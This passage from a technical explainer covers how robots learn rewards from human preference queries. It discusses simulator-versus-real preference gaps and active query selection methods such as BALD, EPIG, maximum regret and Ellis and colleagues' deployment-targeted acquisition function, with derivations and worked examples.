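$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68,$$

which is almost exactly what the experiment found. If VR revealed something that screens hide, one might also expect the two screen views to agree with each other more than with VR, and they agreed slightly less.

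There are hints that the display affects which paths people prefer. When people changed their answer between VR and a screen, they tended to choose shorter and straighter paths on the screen, sometimes closer to the person. The researchers didn't test whether this tendency was significant. They also trained a policy on the answers from each display. The average closest distance to the person was 1.33 m for the policy from VR, 1.20 m for the one from the overhead view, and 1.25 m for a policy trained without any preferences. The researchers trained only one policy per display, and a second training run might well shift these distances by several centimetres.

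### Choices that cost nothing

People in a simulator don't face the real consequences of their choices. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people to protect computer servers in two campus buildings with the help of patrolling robots. Half walked around the campus, and the other half moved an avatar through an on-screen copy of it. Trust and performance didn't differ significantly between the groups, but with 14 people in each, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more.

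Their strategies did differ. People on the real campus mostly stayed in the monitoring room and watched the screens, while people in the virtual one more often patrolled between buildings. The obvious explanation is that real walking is tiring. The evidence comes from interviews and from what people said during the task, and the researchers who coded it knew which group each person was in. Still, the lack of physical effort in a simulator could distort a learned reward. A participant may not mind if a simulated robot leaves the coffee at the far end of the table, because nobody has to fetch it.

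Economists have measured a similar problem called *hypothetical bias*, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the purchase is real. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35, and a few ratios were far higher. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods*, analysed 77 studies and found an average overstatement of 21%. The overstatement was larger for indirect methods, such as having people choose between products with different features and prices, than for asking directly about price. Indirect methods more closely resemble preference queries.

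None of these studies involved robots, so their percentages don't transfer, but the mechanism might. Suppose someone values a careful delivery 1.0 more than a quick one, before subtracting 1.2 for the extra wait. In the house, where the wait is real, they choose the careful delivery 45% of the time. If they overstate the 1.0 by 35% when no real wait is involved, they choose it 54% of the time. A robot trained on those answers would be slower than its owner wants.

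### Three causes and what can fix them

Suppose the coffee robot can take route A or route B, and people in the simulator choose A 65% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.6. People in the house might answer differently for three reasons.

**The display leaves something out.** Perhaps the real motors whine on route A, and people dislike the noise enough to lower the route's reward by 1.0. The difference in reward becomes −0.4, and they choose A only 40% of the time. A better display can fix this. Here it would need sound, which the simulation and videos of Tsoi and colleagues lacked. It is also easy to show the scene from where the person will sit. Force and heat are much harder to reproduce, and no ethical experiment can reproduce a real chance of a burn.

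**People answer more carelessly.** Suppose the difference of 0.6 affects people's choices half as much in the simulator as in the house, because they pay less attention to a simulated robot. They then choose A 57% of the time in the simulator and 65% in the house. More realistic graphics may hold their attention. A noise model can also correct for the carelessness by giving the reliability β a different value in each setting.

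If all the answers come from one setting, this kind of carelessness does little harm even without the correction, because it halves every reward difference and leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction matters when a learner combines simulated and real answers. Methods that assume one fixed response model for both omit it.

The form of the noise matters too. People might instead answer 10% of queries at random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. Fitting the reward without accounting for these random answers then shrinks a reward difference of 3 to about 2.3, but a difference of 0.6 only to 0.54. This uneven shrinkage can change how the robot weighs a small sure benefit against a gamble.

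Neither kind of carelessness can turn a 65% majority into a minority. If most people prefer A in the simulator and B in the house, and there are enough answers to rule out chance, something other than carelessness has changed. Carelessness doesn't explain hypothetical bias either, because random mistakes would not consistently push stated values up. Economists reduce this bias by making some choices binding, so that people have to pay. A robot developer could try the same by telling participants that the robot will use their chosen route in their own home for the next week.

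**The preference itself differs.** Someone may see and hear everything relevant in the simulator, answer carefully, and still want more distance when the coffee is passing their own face. A perfect display would not change their answer in the simulator, and a noise model would treat a sincere preference as a mistake. The only remedy is to ask people in the real setting. Those questions can't safely include the worst behaviour, so the reward for it will still depend partly on simulated answers.

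Even people's answers about a real robot may become outdated. Dallas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people at first behaved less trustingly towards a virtual robot than a real one, and another in which differences in the distance people kept shrank over time. A new owner might want a metre of clearance on the first day but be happy with half a metre a month later, so the robot would have to ask again.

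## Why do standard ways of choosing questions overlook deployment?

People can answer only a few queries, so a developer wants each answer to improve the reward as much as possible. Active learning methods choose these queries automatically. Most of them pick the query whose answer should reveal the most about the reward's parameters, but their formulas don't include the trajectories that the reward will score in deployment. They can therefore use the few available queries on details that make no difference there.

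### How a learner picks its next query

An active learner of rewards keeps a probability distribution over the weights w and repeats four steps:

1. Score the candidate queries with an *acquisition function*.
2. Put the query with the highest score to a person.
3. Multiply the probability of each w by the probability that w gave to the person's answer.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1, and return to step 1.

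Planning an optimal sequence of queries is computationally intractable, so nearly all methods choose one query or a small batch at a time. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, represented the distribution over reward weights with 1,000 samples and searched 500,000 pairs of simulated trajectories for each batch of ten queries.

A popular acquisition function is *volume removal*, which Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Step 3 reduces the total probability before step 4 restores it, and the amount lost is the volume removed. Since the learner doesn't know the answer in advance, it scores a query by the smaller of the two possible losses:

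$$\min\Big\{\,\mathbb{E}_w\big[1-P(\xi^A \succ \xi^B \mid w)\big],\;\; \mathbb{E}_w\big[1-P(\xi^B \succ \xi^A \mid w)\big]\Big\}$$

A query gets the highest score, ½, when the learner considers both answers equally likely. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) show in *Asking Easy Questions* that a query with the same clip on both sides also gets this score, although its answer reveals nothing. The method works in practice only because the search usually settles on another query first. Those queries can still be hard to answer. In the paper's example, a robot is unsure which speed between 0 and 10 m/s people want, so it asks them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s.

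Bıyık and colleagues instead use the *mutual information* between the answer y and the weights:

$$I(w;y) = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(y \mid w)\big]$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss. H(y) is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, and the subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew w, because people answer noisily. A good query therefore has an answer that the learner can't predict but the person finds easy to give. A query with two identical clips scores 1 − 1 = 0.

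*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two methods in simulations and with real users, including on a physical Fetch robot. Participants answered 15 questions from each method. The mutual information method led to faster learning in every case and fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) had already used the same quantity in general machine learning, under the name BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement). Researchers had long defined it as the expected drop in uncertainty about the parameters, which is hard to compute when there are many of them. The form above gives the same number but needs only the entropy of a yes-or-no answer.

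### Information that the robot will never use

Suppose the coffee robot's developer is unsure about two unrelated preferences. Some customers want a wide detour around a laptop and others resent the delay, so the reward difference between the detour and the direct path is either +3 or −3, with equal probability. Customers also disagree about detours around a person, but the simulator never brings the arm very close to anyone, so the reward difference in its clips is only +1 or −1.

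A customer would answer the laptop query in line with their preference 95% of the time, so the query has a mutual information of 0.72 bits. For the person query, the customer would do so 73% of the time, which gives 0.16 bits. BALD therefore chooses the laptop query. If the robot is going to a house without a laptop, the answer makes the learner more certain about the reward but doesn't improve any of its predictions there.

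This omission is partly deliberate. Houlsby and colleagues note that a developer may not know the test distribution in advance, or may want a model that does well at many tasks. That is a good reason to use BALD for a reward that many different robots will share, but a weaker one when the developer knows roughly which house the robot is going to.

The usual measure of success also hides the problem. Bıyık and Sadigh judge a learned reward by an alignment metric, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weight vectors. This metric includes the laptop weight whether or not there will be a laptop in deployment, so a method that wastes questions on laptops still scores higher for learning that weight.

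### Asking about behaviour instead of weights

Many different weight vectors can lead to the same best path. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a simulated car and found that the quality of the resulting paths fell into a few distinct levels, although the weights themselves varied smoothly. They therefore choose queries by how costly a mistake would be. Let c(P, w) be the cost of path P under weights w, and let P_w be the cheapest path under w. The regret of acting on w when the truth is w′ is the ratio

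$$r(w, w') = \frac{c(P_w,\, w')}{c(P_{w'},\, w')},$$

and the method shows the person the two paths with the largest value of

$$p(w)\,p(w')\,\big[\,r(w,w') + r(w',w)\,\big].$$

For example, suppose a hurried customer assigns a cost of 2 to the direct path and 5 to the detour, while a worried customer assigns 9 and 3. The regrets are 5/2 = 2.5 and 9/3 = 3, so this pair of paths makes a good query as long as both kinds of customer remain plausible. If two weight vectors lead to the same path, both regrets are 1, the minimum.

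On a simple driving task with simulated users, maximum regret and mutual information did equally well. In another task, a mobile robot had to cross a building with 18 areas that the user had marked as desirable or undesirable. Maximum regret found the best path in nearly every trial after five queries. With mutual information, the path was still about 15% worse than the best one on average after eight queries.

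Wilde and colleagues also tested which kind of error predicts performance in new situations. They generated 200 wrong estimates for each of 40 true weight vectors, rather than learning the estimates. In the driving task, the extra cost of the path in the original scene had a correlation of 0.92 with the extra cost when the other car started elsewhere, compared with only 0.28 for the error in the weights. In the building, neither error predicted performance when the start and goal changed, because a new route passes through different marked areas. Choosing questions by maximum regret thus avoids wasting them on weights that don't affect the current task, but those weights may matter for the next one.

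Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, go further and choose queries that help to identify the best policy. Their method, IDRL, samples several plausible rewards and trains a policy on each. With Ĝ(π) as the learner's uncertain estimate of policy π's return, it finds the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, then the query that reveals most about that difference:

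$$\pi_1, \pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi'} H\big(\hat G(\pi) - \hat G(\pi')\big), \qquad q^* = \arg\max_q I\big(\hat G(\pi_1) - \hat G(\pi_2);\, y_q\big)$$

In the paper's example, a robot collecting food has time for only four moves, and only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. It solves the task with two queries instead of four.

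IDRL can save many queries. In one experiment, simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the learner could ask for 20 ratings of short clips. For a swimming robot, the regret (this time a difference in return) was 2.4 with IDRL and between 11.8 and 13.3 with three other methods, including mutual information. IDRL's learned reward was not necessarily more accurate overall. On eight standard movement tasks, IDRL learned faster on average but did worse than random queries in a few. It also took much longer to run, about 40 hours on the corridor tasks compared with two or three for the other methods.

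But IDRL considers only policies for the environment in which it learns. If someone moves a wall so that the robot must choose between the cherry and the pear, its two answers about apples and corn don't help. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest aiming for good policies over a distribution of environments.

### Expected predictive information gain

The *expected predictive information gain* (EPIG) measures how much an answer would improve predictions on a target distribution. It comes from general machine learning but applies directly to preferences. Let x be a candidate pair of trajectories and y the person's answer. Let x\* be a pair from the target distribution p\*, and y\* the answer a person would give to it. The derivation takes three steps.

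1. If the learner observes y, its uncertainty about y\* falls by H(y\* | x\*) − H(y\* | x\*, x, y).
2. The learner has to choose x before seeing y, so it averages this drop over the answers it expects. The result is the mutual information between the two answers, I(y; y\* | x, x\*).
3. The robot will meet many situations, so the learner also averages over pairs from the target distribution:

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x^* \sim p^*}\big[\, I(y;\, y^* \mid x, x^*) \,\big]$$

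To compute this, the learner needs the probability of each combination of answers. The two answers are independent once w is known, so

$$P(y, y^* \mid x, x^*) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\,P(y \mid x, w)\; P(y^* \mid x^*, w)\,\big].$$

The calculation needs only the samples of w that BALD uses, and it doesn't require refitting the reward for each possible answer. It takes more computation than BALD because it runs once for every sampled target pair. Nobody has to label those pairs, so they could be recordings of a real robot that no participant sees.

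A query's EPIG score can never exceed its BALD score, because the answer y carries information about the target prediction y\* only through the weights w. The difference between the scores is the information about the weights that doesn't help with the target predictions.

In the coffee robot example, if every comparison in the house involves a reward difference of 3 in one direction or the other, an answer about the person in the simulator agrees with an answer about the person in the house 71% of the time (0.73 × 0.95 + 0.27 × 0.05). The simulator answer therefore gives 0.13 bits of information about the house answer.

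| Query | Volume removal | Mutual information | EPIG, no laptop in the house | EPIG, laptop in 30% of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same clip twice | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laptop detour | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Person detour | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Volume removal doesn't distinguish between the three queries. EPIG favours the person query in a house without a laptop, but the laptop query where 30% of comparisons are about laptops. EPIG can therefore choose the wrong question if its target distribution is wrong.

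The idea goes back to MacKay (1992), whose *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* described three criteria, each for a different thing one might want information about. One of them, the mean marginal information gain, averages the information gained about predictions at a fixed set of inputs. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021) revived it as EPIG in *Test Distribution—Aware Active Learning*. One of their motivating cases resembles the simulator problem, in that a researcher wants to predict the structure of complex human proteins but can get labels only for simpler ones.

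Kirsch and colleagues also show that the query with the highest EPIG minimises the expected cross-entropy loss on the target distribution, but the expectation uses the model's own predictions, which may be wrong. MacKay warned that all three criteria assume a correct hypothesis space, and that this may be their main weakness. For instance, in the earlier example of a linear reward for speed, the learner is almost certain that the slope is +3 after many comparisons of speeds 0 and 1. BALD and EPIG then give a score near zero to a comparison of speeds 3 and 4, the one query that would reveal the mistake.

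### How much does ignoring the target cost?

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, prove that data can be highly informative about a model's parameters and still give almost no information about the predictions of interest. Their example uses a Gaussian process, which learns a curve by assuming that nearby inputs have similar values. The learner wants to predict the curve between 0 and 1, but takes M noisy measurements at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². These points are so far apart that each measurement gives about half a bit of new information about the curve. With M = 10 the total is about 5 bits, but even the nearest measurement, at 10, has a correlation of only e⁻⁸¹ with the curve at 1. As M grows, the information about the parameters (here, the whole curve) goes to infinity, while the information about the predictions between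 0 and 1 goes to zero.

A simulation shows the same failure with a fixed budget. The task was to sort points in a plane into two classes using 50 labels, and most points lay near the centre. BALD's accuracy fell as Bickford Smith and colleagues gave it a larger pool of points to choose from. With 100,000 points, BALD did much worse than random selection, while EPIG still performed well. A larger pool contains more extreme points, and the model is uncertain about them because they are far from the points it was trained on. BALD therefore selects them, even though their labels provide little information about typical points.

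The pool's underlying distribution didn't change as it grew, so this failure can happen without distribution shift. BALD doesn't represent any input distribution, either for training or deployment. A robot developer who generates millions of extra simulated trajectories to give the learner more choice could therefore end up with worse questions, even if the robot is only ever used in simulation.

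EPIG's advantage was less dramatic on standard benchmarks. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested it on telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, with two kinds of model, 300 labels and 20 runs each. EPIG clearly beat BALD in some cases and matched it in others. They then built three versions of a handwritten-digit task:

| Version | Digits in the pool | Digits in the target |
|---|---|---|
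| Curated | All ten, equally common | All ten, equally common |
| Unbalanced | 5–9 each ten times as common as 0–4 | All ten, equally common |
| Redundant | All ten, equally common | Only 1 and 7 |

EPIG beat both BALD and random selection on all three. The gap between EPIG and BALD was largest on the redundant version, where 80% of the pool was irrelevant. EPIG also did well when the researchers had no target samples and used the pool as a substitute. That is encouraging for a developer with only a rough idea of deployment, but the pool contained plenty of 1s and 7s. A pool is a worse substitute when it lacks situations that occur in deployment, as when a simulator has no hallway but the house does.

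Houlsby and colleagues' results suggest that ignoring the target often does little harm. They compared BALD with a method that could see all the test inputs. The method that saw the test inputs needed slightly more labels than BALD to reach the same accuracy, a median of 1.4 extra. However, the pool and the test inputs came from the same datasets, so the pool contained few irrelevant inputs to avoid.

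How much overlooking deployment hurts probably also depends on the reward model. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that in a linear model, less uncertainty about the parameters usually means less uncertainty about all predictions. BALD is therefore unlikely to choose many unhelpful queries for a reward with four features that all vary in the house. The risk is much greater for a model with many irrelevant parameters. Tosh, Tec and Tansey (2022), in *Targeted Active Learning for Probabilistic Models*, prove that learning all d weights of a linear regression takes a number of queries at least proportional to d, while learning only the k weights of interest can take a number proportional to k. If only 4 of 100 weights matter, targeting them could greatly reduce the number of queries. None of this evidence comes from learned rewards, and EPIG's experiments used ordinary classification tasks.

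### A method from 2026

Some new methods still leave the target out. El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, learn the objective for a controller that repeatedly plans a short way ahead. Their acquisition function for choosing from a pool of trajectory pairs is

$$a = \big(0.5 - |P - 0.5|\big)\times D,$$

where P is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first trajectory. D adds the distance between the two trajectories to their distance from the nearest pair already labelled. Including the distance between the two trajectories penalises near-identical clips, which was volume removal's weakness. But P comes from a single fitted model, so the score can't tell whether the model lacks data or the person simply has no preference. Nothing in it refers to deployment, and the preference for unfamiliar pairs could favour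 odd trajectories in much the same way as BALD.

The method worked well in its own test, a simulation of three masses joined by springs and a user who prefers them to settle quickly. A controller trained on 20 initial comparisons and 20 chosen by the method settled the masses in 8.48 time steps on average, compared with 8.86 for one trained on all 300 available comparisons. The simulated user preferred the first controller for 101 of 200 starting states. But the starting states came from the same range as in training, and the springs didn't change, so the test can't show whether 40 comparisons would be enough for a different machine.

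That may be all that matters for an engineer who knows the controller's operating range. But a developer moving a reward from a simulator to a house needs a way to specify where the learner must get the reward right. The acquisition function of Ellis and colleagues provides one.

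## How can questions asked in a simulator be aimed at real-world behaviour?

Ellis and colleagues take queries from a simulator and score them using a separate set of trajectories from the real robot. The learner uses the real trajectories only to check how closely the rewards that are still plausible agree. A query scores highly if its answer is expected to bring those rewards closer to agreement about the real trajectories. As with EPIG, nobody has to label the real trajectories.

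For the coffee robot, a developer might record a few hundred trips through the house. If half the plausible rewards rank the hallway trips above the dining-room trips and the other half reverse the order, the learner should look for a simulator query that separates the two halves. If the rewards disagree only about laptops, and no recorded trip passes a laptop, the disagreement doesn't matter.

### Deriving the score

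Let f(R_w, R) be an alignment metric, which is higher when the learned reward R_w agrees more closely with the person's true reward R. After K queries the learner has data D_K and a belief P(w | D_K) over the weights. Ideally, it would choose queries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim P(w \mid D_K)}\big[\, f(R_w, R)\,\big],$$

but it can't compute this because it doesn't know R. Ellis and colleagues replace R with a second draw from the same belief:

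$$\mathbb{E}_{w,\,w' \sim P(\cdot \mid D_K)}\big[\, f(R_w, R_{w'})\,\big]$$

The belief gives the probability that each candidate reward is the true one, so averaging over w′ means averaging over what the true reward might be. This assumes that the best-aligned reward in the model class predicts people's answers about as well as the true reward does. Ellis and colleagues call the assumption mild, but it can fail when the model is misspecified. The plausible rewards can then agree perfectly about the real trajectories and all be wrong, as with EPIG.

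Like nearly all active learning methods, this one is greedy and plans only one query ahead. It picks the query Q with the highest expected agreement after one more answer q:

$$\arg\max_Q\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{w,\,w' \sim P(\cdot \mid D,\,Q,\,q)}\big[\, f(R_w, R_{w'})\,\big]\Big]$$

Computing this directly would be very slow. The inner average uses the learner's belief after the answer, so the learner would need new samples for each possible answer to each candidate query. A search over 500,000 pairs, like Bıyık and Sadigh's, would take a million rounds of sampling.

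Bayes' rule avoids this. The updated probability of w is

$$P(w \mid D, Q, q) = \frac{P(w \mid D)\; P(q \mid Q, w)}{P(q \mid Q, D)}.$$

The inner average contains this expression twice, once for w and once for w′, so P(q | Q, D) appears squared in the denominator. The outer average multiplies by P(q | Q, D), which cancels one of the two. The result is equation (10) in the paper:

$$\arg\max_Q \sum_{q \in Q} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,\,w'}\big[\,P(q \mid Q, w)\; P(q \mid Q, w')\; f(R_w, R_{w'})\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w''}\big[\,P(q \mid Q, w'')\,\big]}$$

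All the averages now use the current belief, so a single set of samples serves for every candidate query. The metric f doesn't depend on the query either, so the learner can compute it in advance. One round then has four steps:

1. Draw M weight vectors from the current belief.
2. Score the real trajectories with each of them, and fill an M × M table F with the agreement between every two rewards.
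3. For each simulator query and each possible answer, compute the probabilities p₁, …, p_M that the M rewards give to that answer.
4. For each answer, compute Σᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ Fᵢⱼ / (M Σᵢ pᵢ). Add the results for the two answers, and ask the query with the highest total.

Only step 2 requires the real trajectories. The learner also does not have to compute the best policy or path for a given reward, which Wilde and colleagues' maximum-regret method and Lindner and colleagues' IDRL both require.

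### A choice between two queries

Suppose the coffee robot's reward has two weights, one for distance from people and one for distance from laptops. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the house has people but no laptops. Query A shows two trips that differ by 1 in distance from a person. Query B shows two trips that differ by 2 in distance from a laptop.

In query A, a customer whose first weight is +1 picks the trip farther from the person 73% of the time. In query B, a customer whose second weight is +1 picks the trip farther from the laptop 88% of the time. The mutual information between the answer and the weights is about 0.16 bits for A and 0.47 bits for B, so a standard learner chooses query B.

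Now let f be 1 if two rewards have the same first weight and 0 otherwise. For either answer to query A, equation (10) gives

$$\frac{\tfrac14\,(0.73^2 + 0.27^2)}{\tfrac12} \approx 0.30,$$

and the two answers together give 0.61. In query B, the answer doesn't depend on the first weight. Each answer therefore contributes (½ × ½ × ½) / ½ = 0.25, for a total of 0.50, and the learner chooses A.

Each total is the probability that two random draws from the belief about the first weight match. After an answer to A, the belief is 73% to 27%, so the probability is 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61. After an answer to B, the belief is still 50% to 50%, so the probability is 0.5.

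| | Mutual information | Agreement on the first weight | Agreement on both weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No query | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Query A (person) | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Query B (laptop) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The last column uses a metric that is 1 only if both weights match. This metric favours B, as mutual information does, so the preference for A comes from the choice of metric, not the rest of the formula.

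If the house does have laptops, the choice depends on how often they matter. Suppose a share s of the comparisons in the house are about laptops and the rest are about people. Query A then raises the expected fraction of comparisons on which two rewards agree by 0.11 × (1 − s), and query B raises it by 0.29 × s. The learner should ask about laptops once s exceeds about 27%.

No metric can make up for a query that the simulator can't show. If the two features always move together in the simulator, as speed and tilt did, the answers determine only the sum of the weights. If that sum is 0, the remaining candidates are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), and agreement on the first weight stays at 0.50 after any number of answers. Computing the agreement takes no labels, so a developer can watch it during training and see that the questions have stopped helping while the candidate rewards still differ on behaviour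 in the house.

### Three ways to measure agreement

The example's metric works only because there are so few possible rewards. Ellis and colleagues propose three metrics for realistic cases.

**Log-likelihood.** Let 𝒬 be a set of pairs of trajectories from the real robot. The metric takes the trajectory that one reward ranks higher in each pair and measures how probable that choice is under the other reward:

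$$f^{LL}(R_w, R_{w'}) = g(R_w, R_{w'}) + g(R_{w'}, R_w), \qquad g(R_w, R_{w'}) = \sum_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \log P\big(q = \arg\max_{\xi \in Q} R_{w'}(\xi) \,\big|\, Q, R_w\big)$$

If the first reward scores the hallway trip 2 higher than the dining-room trip and the second scores it 1 higher, this pair of trips contributes −0.13 − 0.31 = −0.44. If the second reward instead scores the dining-room trip 1 higher, the contribution drops to −3.44.

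One drawback is that the score depends on confidence as well as agreement. Two identical rewards that each favour the hallway by 0.1 score −1.29 on this pair, while two that each favour it by 3 score −0.10. Doubling all the weights would therefore raise the score without changing any rankings. The score makes most sense when the weights have a fixed overall size.

The EPIC version of f is the negative EPIC distance. This metric needs a record of each step's state, action and next state, so it can't compare rewards that score only whole trajectories.

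**The ρ-projection.** This metric turns each reward into a list of probabilities over N trajectories from deployment:

$$\rho(R_w) = \frac{\big[\exp R_w(\xi_1),\, \dots,\, \exp R_w(\xi_N)\big]}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp R_w(\xi_i)}, \qquad f^{\rho}(R_w, R_{w'}) = -\big\|\rho(R_w) - \rho(R_{w'})\big\|_2$$

Each number is the probability that a person would pick that trajectory from all N. The idea comes from Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*. They were searching for rewards that explain an expert's demonstrations, and wanted rewards that do so about equally well to lie close together.

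The ρ-projection gives the most weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. If three trips have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A reward function that swaps the two worst trips is 0.22 away from the original, and one that swaps the two best is 0.59 away. Preference accuracy would count each swap as one wrong pair. The uneven weighting is probably an advantage, since mistakes at the top do the most harm in training.

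Mutual information also fits into equation (10), if f is the logarithm of the probability that the updated belief gives to w. This f doesn't involve w′, so the average over w′ cancels with the denominator. This leaves the negative expected entropy of the updated belief, and maximising that is the same as maximising mutual information. Ellis and colleagues admit that this stretches their notation, since f now depends on the data. This f is hardly an alignment metric, because it doesn't compare two rewards or use any trajectories from deployment. The equivalence is still useful, because it shows that a developer can make a standard learner take deployment into account by replacing f.

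### How good is a greedy choice?

Choosing the best query at each step can produce a poor plan overall. In *Adaptive Submodularity*, Golovin and Krause (2010) prove a guarantee for this greedy approach when the objective meets two conditions. It must be *adaptive monotone*, which means that no question is expected to lower it, and *adaptive submodular*, which means that a given question never becomes more valuable after further answers. A greedy learner then achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best possible plan achieves with the same number of questions. (Ellis and colleagues misprint this as 1 − 1/ϵ.) The theorem also assumes that the objective is never negative. All three metrics are zero or below, so applying the theorem to them requires adding a constant first, and the 63% then refers to the shifted score.

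The guarantee is conditional, and Ellis and colleagues don't prove that any of their metrics meets its conditions. The second condition already fails in the two-weight example. At the start, query A raises the expected agreement on the first weight by 0.11. After one answer, another question of the same kind would add only 0.07. But if the second answer contradicts the first, the belief returns to 50/50, and a third such question would again add 0.11. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, even though repeatedly asking about people is clearly the right plan.

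*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) studies a closely related problem, in which a learner needs to know only which group contains the true hypothesis. Suppose 100 reward functions are equally likely, 99 of them make the robot take the hallway, and one makes it take the detour. Each query can confirm or rule out a single reward function. One query about the detour reward function is enough to determine what the robot should do, but a learner that tries to identify the exact reward function needs about 50 queries on average.

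A greedy learner can do badly even when it focuses on the right groups. Suppose the robot's behaviour depends only on whether the two weights have the same sign. An answer about one weight alone gives no information about whether the signs match, so queries A and B each have a value of zero, although together they would help. Golovin and colleagues prove that, for this reason, greedily maximising information gain about the groups can take vastly more queries than the best plan.

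Their own algorithm, EC², draws a line between every two hypotheses in different groups, weighted by the product of their prior probabilities. Each answer removes hypotheses along with their lines, and the algorithm picks the query that is expected to remove the most weight. Because this objective is adaptive submodular, the expected number of queries is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the minimum, where p is the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis. For 100 equally likely hypotheses and no noise, that is a factor of about 10. To handle noise, the algorithm treats each possible pattern of mistaken answers as a separate hypothesis, which makes p much smaller and the bound much weaker.

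*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) also defines the value of feedback by the reward's intended use, but chooses the feedback with the largest worst-case gain instead of the largest average gain. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a regret bound for an acquisition function that targets the final policy's performance. The method learns from demonstrations, and the experiments use small grid worlds.

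### The three experiments

Ellis and colleagues compared their method with mutual information in three settings. Simulated people answered according to the Bradley–Terry model, and about 95% of their answers agreed with the true reward.

In the first experiment, each trajectory was a list of 15 random feature values. In the source domain, where the queries came from, every feature followed a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the target domain, ten of the features took values very close to −1 or +1. The reward was a weighted sum of the features, and the researchers ran the comparison with 50 random sets of true weights. They left out the EPIC version because the data had no individual steps. The log-likelihood and ρ-projection versions beat mutual information on both metrics, and each did best on its own metric.

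The shift in this experiment is mild. A feature that is −1 or +1 with equal probability also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No feature became irrelevant in the target domain, as laptops would in a house without laptops, and none became much more important.

The second experiment used a robot arm that feeds a patient. The scenario assumed that the experimenters have a Sawyer arm but want a reward for a Jaco arm, a different make. The reward was the negative distance between the end of the arm and a goal position for the spoon, and the learner had to find that position. The experiment used 20 sampled goal positions and 100 random seeds. All three versions of the method beat mutual information on all three metrics.

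Both arms were simulated in *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019), software for research on robot caregivers that models four commercial robots and six tasks, such as dressing and bathing. The experiment therefore tests transfer from one simulated robot to another, without the shaking, sensor errors and other unpredictable behaviour of real hardware.

The third experiment used comments from Reddit. The learner could ask about comments from r/askvet, a forum about sick pets, but needed a reward for the quality of writing in r/askphilosophy. It described each comment by five outputs of sentiment classifiers (such as irony and offensiveness), five readability formulas, and the comment's relevance to the original post. Both comments in a query had to reply to the same post. Ellis and colleagues simulated the answers using 50 random weight vectors, which represented different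 views on good writing.

The log-likelihood and ρ-projection versions again beat mutual information on both metrics. This time, however, the log-likelihood version also beat the ρ-projection version on the ρ-projection metric, though not early in training, when there were few answers. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the greedy approximation may be the cause, or that some metrics suit some domains better. A developer therefore can't assume that putting a metric into equation (10) is the best way to score well on it.

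Ellis and colleagues report an improvement of up to 85% over earlier methods, but don't link that figure to a particular experiment. Their method consistently outperformed the others, but the experiments don't show why. It differs from mutual information both in scoring behaviour instead of weights and in using behaviour from the target domain. Testing a version that measured agreement on source trajectories would separate the two effects, but none of the experiments included one. In the Reddit task, the readability formulas overlap heavily because most combine sentence length with some measure of word difficulty, so many different weights on them give nearly the same ranking in any forum. Scoring behaviour avoids questions that only distinguish between those weights, which would help even without distribution shift.

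### Answers that the response model gets wrong

The simulated people in these experiments behaved just as the learner assumed. If real people judge simulated and real behaviour differently, the learner can't detect the difference using equation (10), because the equation uses a single response model, P(q | Q, w), and nobody answers questions about the real trajectories.

Choosing questions actively can make such a mismatch worse. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) analyses a language model that answers in place of the people whose preferences matter. The model's errors may cancel out over an ordinary mix of comparisons but not over the mix that an active learner selects.

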